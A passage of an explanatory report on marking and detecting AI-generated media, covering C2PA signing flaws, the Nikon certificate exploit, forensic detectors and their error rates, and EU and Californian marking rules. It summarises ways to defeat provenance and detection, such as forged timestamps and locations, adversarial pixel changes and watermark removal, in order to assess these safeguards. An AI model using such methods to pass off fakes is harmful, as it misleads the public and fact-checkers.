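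Young and colleagues limit the top rating to media signed in a secure online service. The owner of an ordinary computer can alter the program that writes the manifest, or make another program use the signing key. Phones are better protected, and protection varies among cameras. Since version 2.3, certificates can indicate how secure the signing device is, but as of January 2026 C2PA had not decided how websites should show this to the public.

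### The Nikon certificates

A camera that signs its photographs must reliably distinguish them from other images. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, used a fault in the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode to obtain Nikon's signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI file, not a photograph of a screen, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The attack required some skill with Nikon's file format and physical possession of a camera with a certificate, but not the private key.

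Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new users from installing certificates but did not withdraw the ones already in cameras. It then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites continued to accept the falsified pictures despite the revocation.

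Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the camera's certificate was revoked in November 2025. More than six months later, they write, Adobe's checker still reported the signature on the AI picture as valid, while another conforming checker, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

Revocation also does not separate fake images from genuine ones. Horshack's camera signed the pug image before Nikon revoked the certificate, and other Z6 III cameras had signed genuine news photographs by then. A checker that tests only whether the certificate was good at the time of signing would accept both the pug image and the news photographs, while one that rejects everything signed with a revoked certificate would reject both.

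The cryptography worked correctly in this case, showing that a Nikon camera had signed the file and that the file had not changed since. But the camera had recorded a false origin for the picture, and a signature cannot verify that.

### Security criticism and C2PA's response

Golaszewski and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and one at the US National Security Agency, argue that C2PA's faults extend beyond false statements. They conclude that it does not provide even the protection against tampering that it promises, and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They tested version 2.2 of the specification and a selection of checkers in their full study, and extended the criticism to version 2.4 in a later summary.

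The most serious finding by Golaszewski and colleagues is that C2PA does not require checkers to look for revoked certificates. If a checker does look, the specification permits only a live query about the certificate and forbids downloadable lists of revoked ones. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, since a live query can reveal what somebody is looking at. The researchers reply that downloadable lists would protect privacy better, because a checker could search them without contacting anyone about a particular file.

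They also replaced the timestamp on a signed picture, and checkers displayed the new date without a warning. This works because the timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An honest timestamping authority stamps only the current time, so the most likely abuse is to make an old picture look recently signed. A photograph of a flood five years ago could then appear to be from this morning.

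Another weakness is that the hash may leave out parts of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored a photograph's location in such a part so that the owner could remove it later for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues falsified the location, and a conforming checker displayed the false location without detecting the change.

Provenance metadata can expire and fail validation even when nobody has tampered with the file. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file had not changed. The C2PA specification, by contrast, describes an example photograph whose manifest would remain valid indefinitely. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

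C2PA tells buyers that a listing under its conformance programme is an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues disagree, saying that certification relies largely on companies' own reports, without anyone examining the source code or the product's behaviour. The contradictory results from conforming checkers support the critics, although a few examples do not show how common they are.

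C2PA had posted no reply to the study on its news page by the end of July 2026, and its general answer to critics predates the study. C2PA (2025) described Content Credentials as "not a cure-all for misinformation", and according to its explainer, they do not judge whether provenance data is true. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a signed statement can be false, but it does not address the finding on revocation. A checker that accepts a compromised certificate also gets the signer wrong, and C2PA's trust model is based on identifying the signer.

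Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. They had blamed contradictory results partly on manifests that did not state which version of the rules they followed. Version 2.3 lets software declare this but does not require it. Version 2.3 also allows exclusions in one more kind of hash, which moves away from their recommendation to protect the whole file.

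These faults matter most when a manifest is used to show that a photograph is real, because an attacker then has a reason to forge one. Someone who only wants to hide that AI made the flooded street does not need to forge anything, because a screenshot removes the manifest. Fixing every fault that Golaszewski and colleagues found would make the surviving manifests more reliable, but it would not keep any more of them attached to AI pictures.

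## Detectors that look for AI content without a mark

A picture made by an open model on someone's own computer may never have had a watermark or a manifest. A forensic detector needs neither, so it is the only disclosure method that can work on content from a generator that never marks its output.

People do little better than guess when they try to spot images from recent AI models. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, that US adults recognise images from early versions of the Midjourney generator about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

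### What the detectors measure

Forensic detectors look for traces left by the way generators make images. Many generators compute a small version of a picture and enlarge it, which leaves faint repeating patterns. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports that early detectors looked for such patterns, while newer ones look for traces that remain after a diffusion model removes its starting noise. Another method runs the suspect picture through the part of a generator that compresses and redraws images. A picture from a similar generator tends to come back almost unchanged, while a photograph tends to change more.

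Many of the strongest detectors now start from a large general-purpose vision model, which developers retrain on real and AI-made images. Because developers don't specify which traces the model should use, it can find ones that no engineer has described, but it can also learn accidental differences between the two sets of images.

Video detectors usually examine individual frames and then look for inconsistencies over time. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe the system sold by their company, BitMind. By default, it samples about 16 frames from a video. If the frames are evenly spaced, a one-minute video is sampled about once every four seconds, so a short AI-made insert may appear in only one frame. Speech detectors analyse the waveform or a map of the frequencies present at each moment.

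General chatbots that accept images can also act as detectors. They analyze the scene as well as the pixels, and may have information about whether the event took place.

Researchers mostly report the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI-made item a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Speech researchers often use the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector wrongly flags real recordings at the same rate as it misses fake ones. Guessing gives 50%. Neither measure shows how a detector performs at the threshold a platform uses.

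### Laboratory files

The best detectors distinguish real from AI-generated media almost perfectly when the files are clean. Gushchin and colleagues ran a 2026 competition with 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators, and the winning team's AUC on unaltered test images was 0.997. In *DetectZoo* (2026), all six speech detectors tested on a sample of a standard 2019 collection had AUCs above 0.978.

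Some laboratory scores are too high because of how researchers built the test. GenImage, a widely used image collection, has a compression bias, so a detector can score well by recognising a file's compression. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reduces the problem by compressing all the generated images in the same way before testing. Gushchin and colleagues matched the resolution, shape and compression of their generated images to those of the real ones, so their result is less likely to be inflated in this way.

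### Generators missing from the training data

Detectors often perform worse on content from generators they were not trained on. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that speech detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard dataset had equal error rates above 50% on recordings from other sources.

Newer detectors do better on generators they were not trained on. *EA-Swin* (2026) describes a video detector that was 98.7% accurate on generators it had trained on and 97.4% on others. But in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), two general video classifiers had average AUCs of only 0.52 and 0.56 across eleven generators, so one detector's good result does not carry over to others.

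The image competition's organisers kept commercial generators out of the official training set, but the winning team collected its own training images from several commercial systems, including a version of Google's Nano Banana. Its score of 0.997 therefore shows what a well-resourced team can do when it anticipates the generators, but not how its detector would perform against an unexpected one.

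Speech detectors have a similar weakness. The detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) was 94.5% accurate overall, but only about 84% accurate on voices from generators built like language models, the dominant type in open-source speech software.

Retraining recovers some of the loss. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of BitMind's detectors on generators the oldest version had not been trained on. Between a November version and one from April 2026, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video.

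### Compression, cropping and re-recording

Gushchin and colleagues also put half of their test images through one to five random changes each, such as blurring, compression and added noise. The winner's AUC fell only from 0.997 to 0.972, but the AUC of the team with the third-best score on clean images fell from 0.995 to 0.834, and that team finished ninth. A detector's score on clean images is therefore a poor guide to how it handles ordinary uploads.

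Video detection can also withstand compression. In *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), the average AUC stayed above 0.92 at the strongest of three common compression settings. BitMind's image detector was more sensitive. On one image collection, its AUC was 0.936 for the originals, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking. Face-sharpening software raised it to 0.996, probably because the software leaves its own traces. That would help catch fakes disguised with such software, but the detector could also flag a real portrait that someone had only sharpened.

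Re-recording weakens detectors more. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), by a company that sells audio detection, cites tests in which detectors had equal error rates of 38% to 56% on speech played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. These rates are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and some are worse.

Trimming affects detectors less than it affects labels at the start of a recording, because the traces detectors look for run through the whole recording. Some open speech detectors accept only four seconds at a time.

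### Content that people have shared

Files collected from social media come from new generators and have been processed in ways that nobody recorded. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) assembled 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users had flagged as possibly AI-made during 2024. The AUCs of open-source detectors were lower on average by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images than on the academic tests for which their developers had published results. The best commercial detectors were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure may be too high because the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake.

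Later detectors score higher on the same collection. BitMind's April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915 on images, against 0.90 for the best commercial detector in the original test, and 0.822 on video, against 0.79. But it had more than a year of extra development, and its makers did the testing. Miyachi and Uys also report that the detector found only 24% of the fake videos when its threshold was set to allow 1% false positives.

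In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested academic, government and commercial detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. The best academic AUCs were about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video, while several commercial tools exceeded 0.94 on images. But about 86% of the images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have been about 86% accurate. Only four of the nine commercial image tools were more accurate than that, and none of the three video tools were more accurate than a program that called every video fake.

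The hardest recent image test is *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many with false claims about news events, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. One detector that averaged 95% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and on AI-made images) on eight earlier collections scored 61% on this one. At least three quarters of the detectors missed the same 222 AI images. The benchmark's AI images were all ones that someone had already exposed, and the 24 detectors did not include the competition winner, although two members of the winning team also worked on the benchmark.

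General chatbots did best, averaging 73% balanced accuracy compared with 58% for detectors that look only at the pixels. Part of the chatbots' advantage came from what surrounded the image. When an image had circulated inside a post, Yu and colleagues also tested the picture cropped out of the post. Cropping raised the average detection rate of the pixel-based detectors by 5 percentage points and lowered that of the chatbots by 13. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a picture of a train because it had a visible Sora mark, then accepted the same picture as plausible news footage after cropping removed the mark. A chatbot that seems to detect AI content without a mark may therefore be relying on a visible one.

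### Deliberate evasion

Someone who wants to evade a detector can search for small pixel changes that lower its score. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, did this against seven detectors at once, then tested the altered images on detectors not used in the search. At a medium strength of alteration, two recent detectors fell from AUCs of 0.93 and 0.78 to 0.34 and 0.15, so they usually gave real images higher scores than fake ones. Three others fell to between 0.56 and 0.67. Random noise of the same strength did far less damage.

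The test is severe in two ways. Eddoubi and colleagues altered the real images as well as the fakes, whereas someone hiding a fake would leave other people's photographs alone. They also saved the results without compression, and a platform's compression might undo some of the changes. Alterations of that strength may be visible, too.

Evasion does not require such expertise. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) collects 156 image-processing tools based on advice in public forums, software repositories and photography tutorials, none of them tuned against the detectors in the test. The most effective tool against each of six recent detectors evaded it 25% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector, although the test used only 105 generated images.

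People can also weaken detection without meaning to. Chandra and colleagues found that background music was associated with a 26% rise in the rate at which speech detectors missed fakes, and many people who make fake clips add music anyway.

### How many flags are correct

If only 1% of uploads are AI-made, a detector that catches 90% of them with a 1% false positive rate will be wrong more often than right when it flags something. If 5% are AI-made, it correctly flags 4,500 out of every 100,000 uploads and wrongly flags 950, so about 83% of its flags are correct. The other 17% are on content that isn't AI-made, such as real photographs of a flood.

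If *p* is the share of uploads that are AI-made, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

- share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table repeats the calculation with measured rates. The two evasion rows assume that everyone who uploads AI images uses the most effective tool, and that the tool's success rate is the share of previously caught images that now get past the detector.

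| Detector and condition | AI-made uploads flagged, of 5,000 | Other uploads flagged, of 95,000 | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false positives | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| Same, after evasion that works 25% of the time | 3,364 | 950 | 78% |
| Same, after evasion that always works | 0 | 950 | 0% |
| BitMind's video detector on the 2024 collection | 1,200 | 950 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the 24 tested by Yu and colleagues | 3,000 | 1,492 | 67% |
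| B-Free, their best pixel-based detector | 1,817 | 2,974 | 38% |

Evasion reduces the number of correct flags but not the number of real photographs wrongly flagged. If only a tenth of the AI uploaders used an evasion tool that always worked, 81% of flags would still be correct, and the detector would look almost as good as before. But the tenth who evaded it would probably include the people with the most to hide.

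Even the measured rates are uncertain. Gemini's false positive rate of 1.57% comes from ten wrong flags on 638 photographs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.9% to 2.9%. The share of flags that are correct would then be between 79% at the lower rate and 52% at the higher one. To establish a false positive rate below 0.1% with reasonable confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 real photographs with no wrong flags.

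A detector can also look more reliable in a test than it would be on a platform if the test contains a larger share of AI-made content. Chandra and colleagues report that 99% of the images flagged by the best commercial detector were fake, but about 61% of the images in their collection were fake. Based on the published figures, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the real images. At the same error rates, only about three quarters of its flags would be correct on a platform where 5% of images were AI-made.

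### Detectors as a back-up

Forensic detectors are most useful when a model doesn't mark its output or a file has lost its metadata, because other methods then have nothing to read. They may also help after a watermark removal attack, since regenerating the image to destroy the watermark should leave traces of the model that redrew it. Gushchin and colleagues included watermark removal attacks in their competition, so the best detectors already have some resistance to them.

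Large companies could afford to analyse the pixels of uploaded images, although Chinese experts have blamed the cost for platforms' reliance on metadata. The competition's second-placed system, which combines two very large models, handles 2.2 images a second on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. At that rate, a platform with a million image uploads a day would need five or six chips. Video would cost much more.

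The case for these detectors is strongest when they help experts decide what to examine first. Journalists and fact-checkers receive content that somebody already doubts, so a far larger share of it is AI-made than of media in general. If half of it is, 99% of flags would be correct for the detector that catches 90% of AI content and wrongly flags 1% of real content, and 97% would be correct for Gemini. A pass is much less reliable, since about 29% of the images that Gemini passed would still be AI-made. An expert can use a flag as a reason to look for the original photograph, but should not treat a pass as proof that the picture is real. When labelling their own collection, Chandra and colleagues similarly never called a recording fake based on detectors alone.

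Running several detectors often doesn't improve accuracy. B-Free caught 79 AI images that Gemini missed. But when Yu and colleagues paired each pixel-based detector with each chatbot and flagged an image if either did, balanced accuracy improved over the chatbot alone in only 35 of 80 pairs, because the pairs also raised more false alarms.

### Automatic public labels

Automatic labels show a detector's mistakes to everyone who sees the post. If a platform with a million uploads a day used the detector in the first row of the table, it would wrongly label 9,500 items daily. *Déjà VAE* (2026), a study of the traces that image generators leave, warns that a false accusation can harm a real person, and argues for reporting false alarms on degraded real photographs. Watermark detectors can also lead to false accusations. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool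 had flagged five images that the politicians who shared them said were not AI-made.

Wrong labels would also add to people's existing suspicion of real recordings. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, people were about as good at recognising fake voices in 2026 as in 2021, but they accepted only 64% of real recordings as real, down from 73%.

A platform could raise the threshold until false flags were rare. That would protect photographers but catch less AI content, and BitMind's video detector already misses 76% of fakes at a 1% false positive rate. Choosing the threshold also requires a large, current set of files whose origin the platform knows. Lin and colleagues point out that users of detection tools rarely have one, and that changes in generators and compression can make a well-chosen threshold wrong. Frequent retraining slows the loss of accuracy, but the platform has to recheck the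 threshold after every update.

Another response is to hedge the label's wording, as China's notice of suspected AI generation does. Such a notice is more accurate than a flat statement that the content is AI-generated, but a photographer whose genuine picture carries it still has to answer the suspicion.

The EU has judged that detectors for unmarked AI content are not yet mature enough. Human review before labelling would catch some errors, especially if photographers could submit originals or signed camera files. On the first row's figures, reviewers would have to check 54,500 flags for every million uploads. Reviewers who cannot tell recent AI images from photographs by eye would also need other evidence. A platform could reasonably reserve review and public labels for posts that are spreading quickly, because fakes do the most harm there and there are few enough cases for someone to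 look for the original.

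## EU and California rules that require marks to survive

The EU and California require companies that offer AI systems to mark the systems' output, rather than relying on platforms to recognise unmarked AI content. Both require the mark to withstand at least some of the changes made to a file after it leaves the company, but neither sets a minimum detection rate.

### Article 50 and its dates

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text, and requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. Providers' marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account costs and the state of the art.

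Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer only has to disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work. People must get the disclosure no later than when they first see or hear the content.

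*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 50 began to apply. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems already on the market before 2 August. Newer systems had to comply from 2 August. The extension covered only the marking duty, not the disclosure of deepfakes.

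Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirms that the extension ended on 2 December. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, says that content published before the obligations began does not need a label retroactively. In October 2026, the provider of an older system could lawfully have left the picture of the flooded street unmarked, but the provider of a system launched in August had to mark it. A missing mark on a picture from 2026 therefore does not show that its provider broke the law.

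### What signing the Code commits a provider to

The voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published on 10 June 2026 turns these general words into specific measures. Providers, deployers, developers of AI models and companies that sell marking tools can sign it. The Code (Bontcheva et al.) distinguishes measures that signatories "will" take, which authorities monitor, from those they "may" take or are "encouraged" to take. Article 50 still binds companies that do not sign, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

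Signatories will mark images, audio and video in two layers, because no single technique yet meets all four of the law's requirements:

- Signed metadata records whether AI generated or altered the content. The signature must make tampering evident, and the record must have a timestamp where the system knows the time.
- An imperceptible watermark in the content itself backs up the metadata.

A provider may switch to another technique, or to a single one, if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good. A single technique is also enough for a product that generates content in a closed environment and keeps it there. Fingerprinting and logging outputs are optional, and a provider can't rely on them alone.

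Text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is at least 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) long. The Code sets this threshold because shorter passages often contain too little text for even a basic level of reliability. A PDF or Word file needs both a watermark and metadata, although copying the text out of it leaves the metadata behind. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark the text of its model Claude.

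A provider must also keep the metadata on files that users submit to its system, as far as feasible, and its terms must prohibit users from deliberately removing such marks. For open-source models, a note in the documentation is enough. Signatories will not offer or promote tools meant to circumvent the marks.

### Free detectors and the February 2027 deadline

Signatories will provide a free detector for every kind of mark they use, because a mark that only its maker can read does little for the public. Detectors for publicly available content must also be open to the public. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge individuals who send very large numbers of requests. The detector must show whether its result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, users can download a signed copy of the result with a hash of the file, which a journalist could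 keep as proof of what the detector reported on a given day.

A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can still read old marks. A provider that closes down without a successor must hand its detector to the authorities.

These duties make it somewhat harder to keep attackers away from the detector. The Code encourages rate limits on requests, but regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society organisations get free access with no limit on volume. An attacker who can pass as an independent researcher would escape the limit. Providers must also delete uploaded content immediately after checking it and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. That makes it harder to notice when somebody repeatedly submits the same picture with small changes.

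A person with a suspect picture currently has to guess which company's checker to use. From the start, signatories must use established standards for metadata, which anyone's software can read. No equivalent standard exists for watermarks, so they have until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one way of connecting their detectors:

- a standard interface that sends a query to the right company's detector
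- a "signpost", a publicly readable mark in the content that identifies which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories that others can join
- another solution that works comparably well

A signpost would be quick to read, but it would tell an attacker which watermark to attack. An attacker who removed only the signpost would leave people unsure where to look. If the signpost is itself an imperceptible mark, it could weaken the main watermark, as second watermarks did in the experiments on academic schemes. The Code requires providers to avoid harming existing watermarks and creating new openings for misuse, but it doesn't specify how.

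The Code makes forensic detection optional because its drafters did not consider the technology mature enough, and a provider that offers it may show the results only to verified experts. The Code therefore does not help an ordinary reader identify a picture as AI-generated if the model that made it never marked its output.

### The robustness measure, item by item

Signatories to the Code promise that their marks and detectors will together "maintain intended performance levels" after common alterations and deliberate attacks. The Code lists the alterations, but each provider decides how strong an alteration its marks and detectors must withstand.

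| Kind of change | Examples in the Code | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to pixel or sound values | Noise, filtering, compression, screenshots, new file formats, voice enhancement | How strong the compression is and how often it happens |
| Changes that move pixels or sound samples | Mirroring, cropping, rotation, resizing, shifts in pitch, stretching in time | How much of the picture remains and how far it turns |
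| Leaving digital form and returning | Printing and scanning, filming a screen, replaying and re-recording sound | Which printer, camera, loudspeaker and room |
| Malicious behaviour | Copying, removal, regeneration and modification of marks | Which attacks are plausible and what the attacker has |

Compression and screenshots are the easiest items to test. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's manifest, so the screenshot test depends on the watermark alone.

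The result of a cropping test can depend on the missing figure. In the earlier model of a watermark, the mark was detectable in 96% of pictures after a mild crop but only 46% after a severe one, so a provider that tested only mild crops would appear to have a robust watermark. The list also ends in "etc." without naming clips cut from a longer recording or pictures placed inside larger ones, both common kinds of reuse.

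Printing and scanning an image is a demanding test because printing loses colour and fine detail, and scanning usually rotates and rescales the image slightly. Re-recorded speech picks up echoes and background noise. The Code separately covers local changes, such as blurring faces for privacy before submitting a picture to the detector.

The wording on attacks is the weakest part of the measure. Providers choose which attacks to consider, based on plausible threats, and measure resilience by whether their solution can verify a mark's "integrity", meaning whether somebody has tampered with it to misrepresent the content's origin. This test suits attacks that copy a watermark onto a real photograph, because a checker could notice that the mark does not belong there, but it suits removal badly. When regeneration has destroyed the watermark and a screenshot has dropped the manifest, the detector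 has no mark to verify, and the picture looks like any other unmarked one.

Providers must use the same metrics for attacks as for reliability on unaltered content. The Code's main example is the detector's error rate, which its glossary describes as the probability of misclassifying content as AI-generated (a false alarm). Removing a watermark causes a missed detection, so a provider that reported only false alarms would show the same rate before and after a successful removal attack. The Code also requires providers to measure how accurately they detect their marks, and an authority could insist on that figure too.

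The Code assesses the marks together, so the layers can compensate for each other. A weak watermark might be acceptable if the provider also keeps fingerprints that can identify cropped copies. Providers can therefore design sensible combinations, but an outside tester who examines only the watermark cannot conclude from a poor result that the whole solution fails.

### Testing without a pass mark

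The measure sets no minimum score, and the word "intended" lets each provider set its own target. Until recognised tests exist, in particular ones endorsed by the Commission's AI Office, signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry practice. They must test before launch and regularly afterwards, under realistic conditions. Inviting outside experts to try to break the marks is optional. A company that builds on another company's model may rely on that company's test results, but it remains responsible under the law.

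An authority could still enforce many of the requirements. It can generate an image and check whether the file has valid signed metadata, whether the provider's detector finds a watermark, and whether the detector is free and open to the public. It can also demand compliance documents and access to the marking and detection systems, then rerun the provider's tests. A provider with no watermark, no detector or no test records would have little defence.

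A dispute over a weak watermark would be harder to settle. If an authority found that cropping to half the area defeated most of a provider's watermarks, but the provider showed that it had met its own target for milder crops, the authority would have to argue that the target fell short of the state of the art. It could point to products that do much better, such as SynthID-O in Google's published comparison. The provider could reply that it lacked access to them or that they cost too much. Article 50 allows for both cost and feasibility, so the outcome would depend on expert evidence about the whole market.

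The enforcing authority depends on the company. The recitals of the amending regulation give the AI Office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and for systems embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, including a small firm that builds an image app on someone else's model. The AI Office can request information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, impose fines and order a system's withdrawal from the market. If a national authority asks it to act, it must decide within four months whether to do so.

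Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

### An icon of any size

A deployer who signs the Code will label deepfakes with the EU's free icon or an equivalent label whose main element is the capital letters "AI", or the national-language acronym where local law requires it. The letters must be the same height, and anyone who resizes the icon must keep its proportions. The Code sets no minimum size. The label may vary with context as long as people can read and recognise it immediately, without clicking anything.

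The Code suggests the top right corner as one suitable place for the label. It sets no minimum height or width, so someone could crop out a small label while losing little of the image. The deployer should normally put the label in the content itself, but the Code also accepts an overlay that appears to be on the content, which a downloaded copy would not include.

The rules for video address reuse more directly. Bontcheva and colleagues mention screenshots and clipped fragments as reasons to repeat the label. Signatories will show the label at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks. They are only encouraged to show it continuously, or throughout the deepfake part of a longer video.

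The Code does not set how often a label must reappear, which greatly affects whether a clip will show it. If a label lasts *d* seconds and reappears every *T* seconds in a long video, the chance that a random clip of *c* seconds shows any of it is (*c* + *d*) / *T*, up to 100%. For a single still, the chance is *d* / *T*. The table uses a 2-second label, China's minimum, because the Code requires only that the label stay long enough for people to notice it.

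| The 2-second label reappears every | 15-second clips that show it | Stills that show it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100% | 20% |
| 30 seconds | 57% | 7% |
| 1 minute | 28% | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 6% | Under 1% |

Repetition can therefore protect clips quite well but does little for screenshots, which the Code names as a reason for it.

For audio-only content, the deployer adds a short spoken disclaimer at the start and, where appropriate, reminders at regular intervals. A recognisable tone can replace the words if the public has learned what it means. If the listener has a screen, such as a car display, it must also show a label.

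The Commission tested the icon on users in several member states before choosing it. All the designs were easy to notice, but those with a word of explanation did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The EU therefore offers one icon with "AI" and "generated", another with "modified" for partly altered content, and a plain one. Signatories are encouraged to add the word but may use the plain icon. The Code's summary gives no sample sizes and reports no comparison of icon sizes, so the research supports the choice of words better than it supports leaving the size open. The Commission has promised to publish the full study.

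### California's changing law

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's duties. Many descriptions of it are out of date. The original 2024 act was to apply from 1 January 2026, but Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853), passed in 2025, delayed the start and added duties for platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and recorders. The California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* puts the start a day earlier than the statute does.

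Two laws of 30 September 2026 changed the act again. Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000) took effect immediately and rewrote the duties of providers (text in CalMatters, 2026). AB 2713 rewrote the duties of platforms before they had begun to apply.

Under AB 853, the act covered only providers with more than a million monthly users, which had to offer users the option of a visible label. SB 1000 removed both the threshold and the option. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that film, television and streaming services are no longer exempt, but video games without user-generated content still are. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people are exempt until 2029.

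The remaining requirement is a hidden mark, which the statute calls a "latent disclosure", in AI-made images, video and audio, but not text. The mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible.

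The statute doesn't specify a technology, but these two requirements point towards the same combination as the EU's, because metadata is easy to remove and a watermark can hold little data. SynthID-O's 136 bits would hold 17 ordinary characters, too few for the full list. California allows the mark to link to a permanent web page instead, so a watermark could carry just an identifier that leads to that page.

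SB 1000 lists cropping, resizing, colour changes and file conversion as "minor modifications". A provider does not have to mark a file, such as a genuine photograph, that its AI system has changed only in these ways. This exemption does not excuse a mark on an AI-made picture that fails after someone crops it, nor does it require the mark to survive any particular crop. The bill includes a legislative finding that provenance information should be resilient to "common transformations", but it does not define that term or list tests that marks must pass.

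Providers must also offer a free, public verification tool. They may limit access to prevent misuse, or send users to another company's tool that reads their marks. If a provider knows that a licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or give notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and report back. The provider does not have to look for such cases.

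### Platforms must keep the data from January 2027

The EU Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata, but from 1 January 2027 California will require social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users to do so.

AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026) requires these platforms to detect provenance data, tell users whether the data identifies content as AI-made or captured by a device, and let them inspect it. As far as technically feasible, a platform must not knowingly strip the data from content that people upload or download. If a platform offers the data as a separate download, it must use a format that makes the data hard to attach to unrelated content.

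These duties cover only data that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications from a standards body. C2PA manifests should qualify. A company's own watermark probably does not unless it leads to such a manifest, which the platform might then have to treat as "associated with" the picture. The law bans removing the data but not making it invalid. A platform that compressed the picture of the flooded street and copied its old manifest across would have kept the data, though the hash would no longer match. The law also requires platforms to give users a reliable indication of origin, so the platform would need to check the manifest when the picture is uploaded and preferably sign a new one.

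The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the new package as banning the deletion of digital watermarks. If this refers to AB 2713, the description is too broad, because that law restricts large platforms, not individuals who crop a picture or remove its watermark.

Sites that host AI models for download also have duties from January 2027. They must not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the required disclosures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). This rule covers open models, which the rest of the act has difficulty covering, but only at the point of download. It does not reach people who already have a model or who switch off its watermark on their own computers. Camera and recorder makers have duties from 1 January 2028, according to TechInformed.

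In California, providers and platforms face a $5,000 penalty per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one failure lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. For a large company, that is far below the EU's maximum. But city attorneys and county counsel can sue as well as the state attorney general, so enforcement doesn't depend on a single office.

### What a regulator can check

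Chinese, European and Californian regulators would need quite different evidence to show that a provider had broken its main duty on marks.

| | China's 5% text height | The EU Code's robustness measure | California's hidden mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | One picture as released, and a ruler | Many marked pictures, edited copies and the provider's detector | The same, and probably expert evidence on attacks |
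| One picture that fails | Proves a breach | Proves little, since good watermarks sometimes fail | Proves little, for the same reason |
| Who sets the test | The state | The provider, until recognised benchmarks exist | The enforcer, and finally a court |
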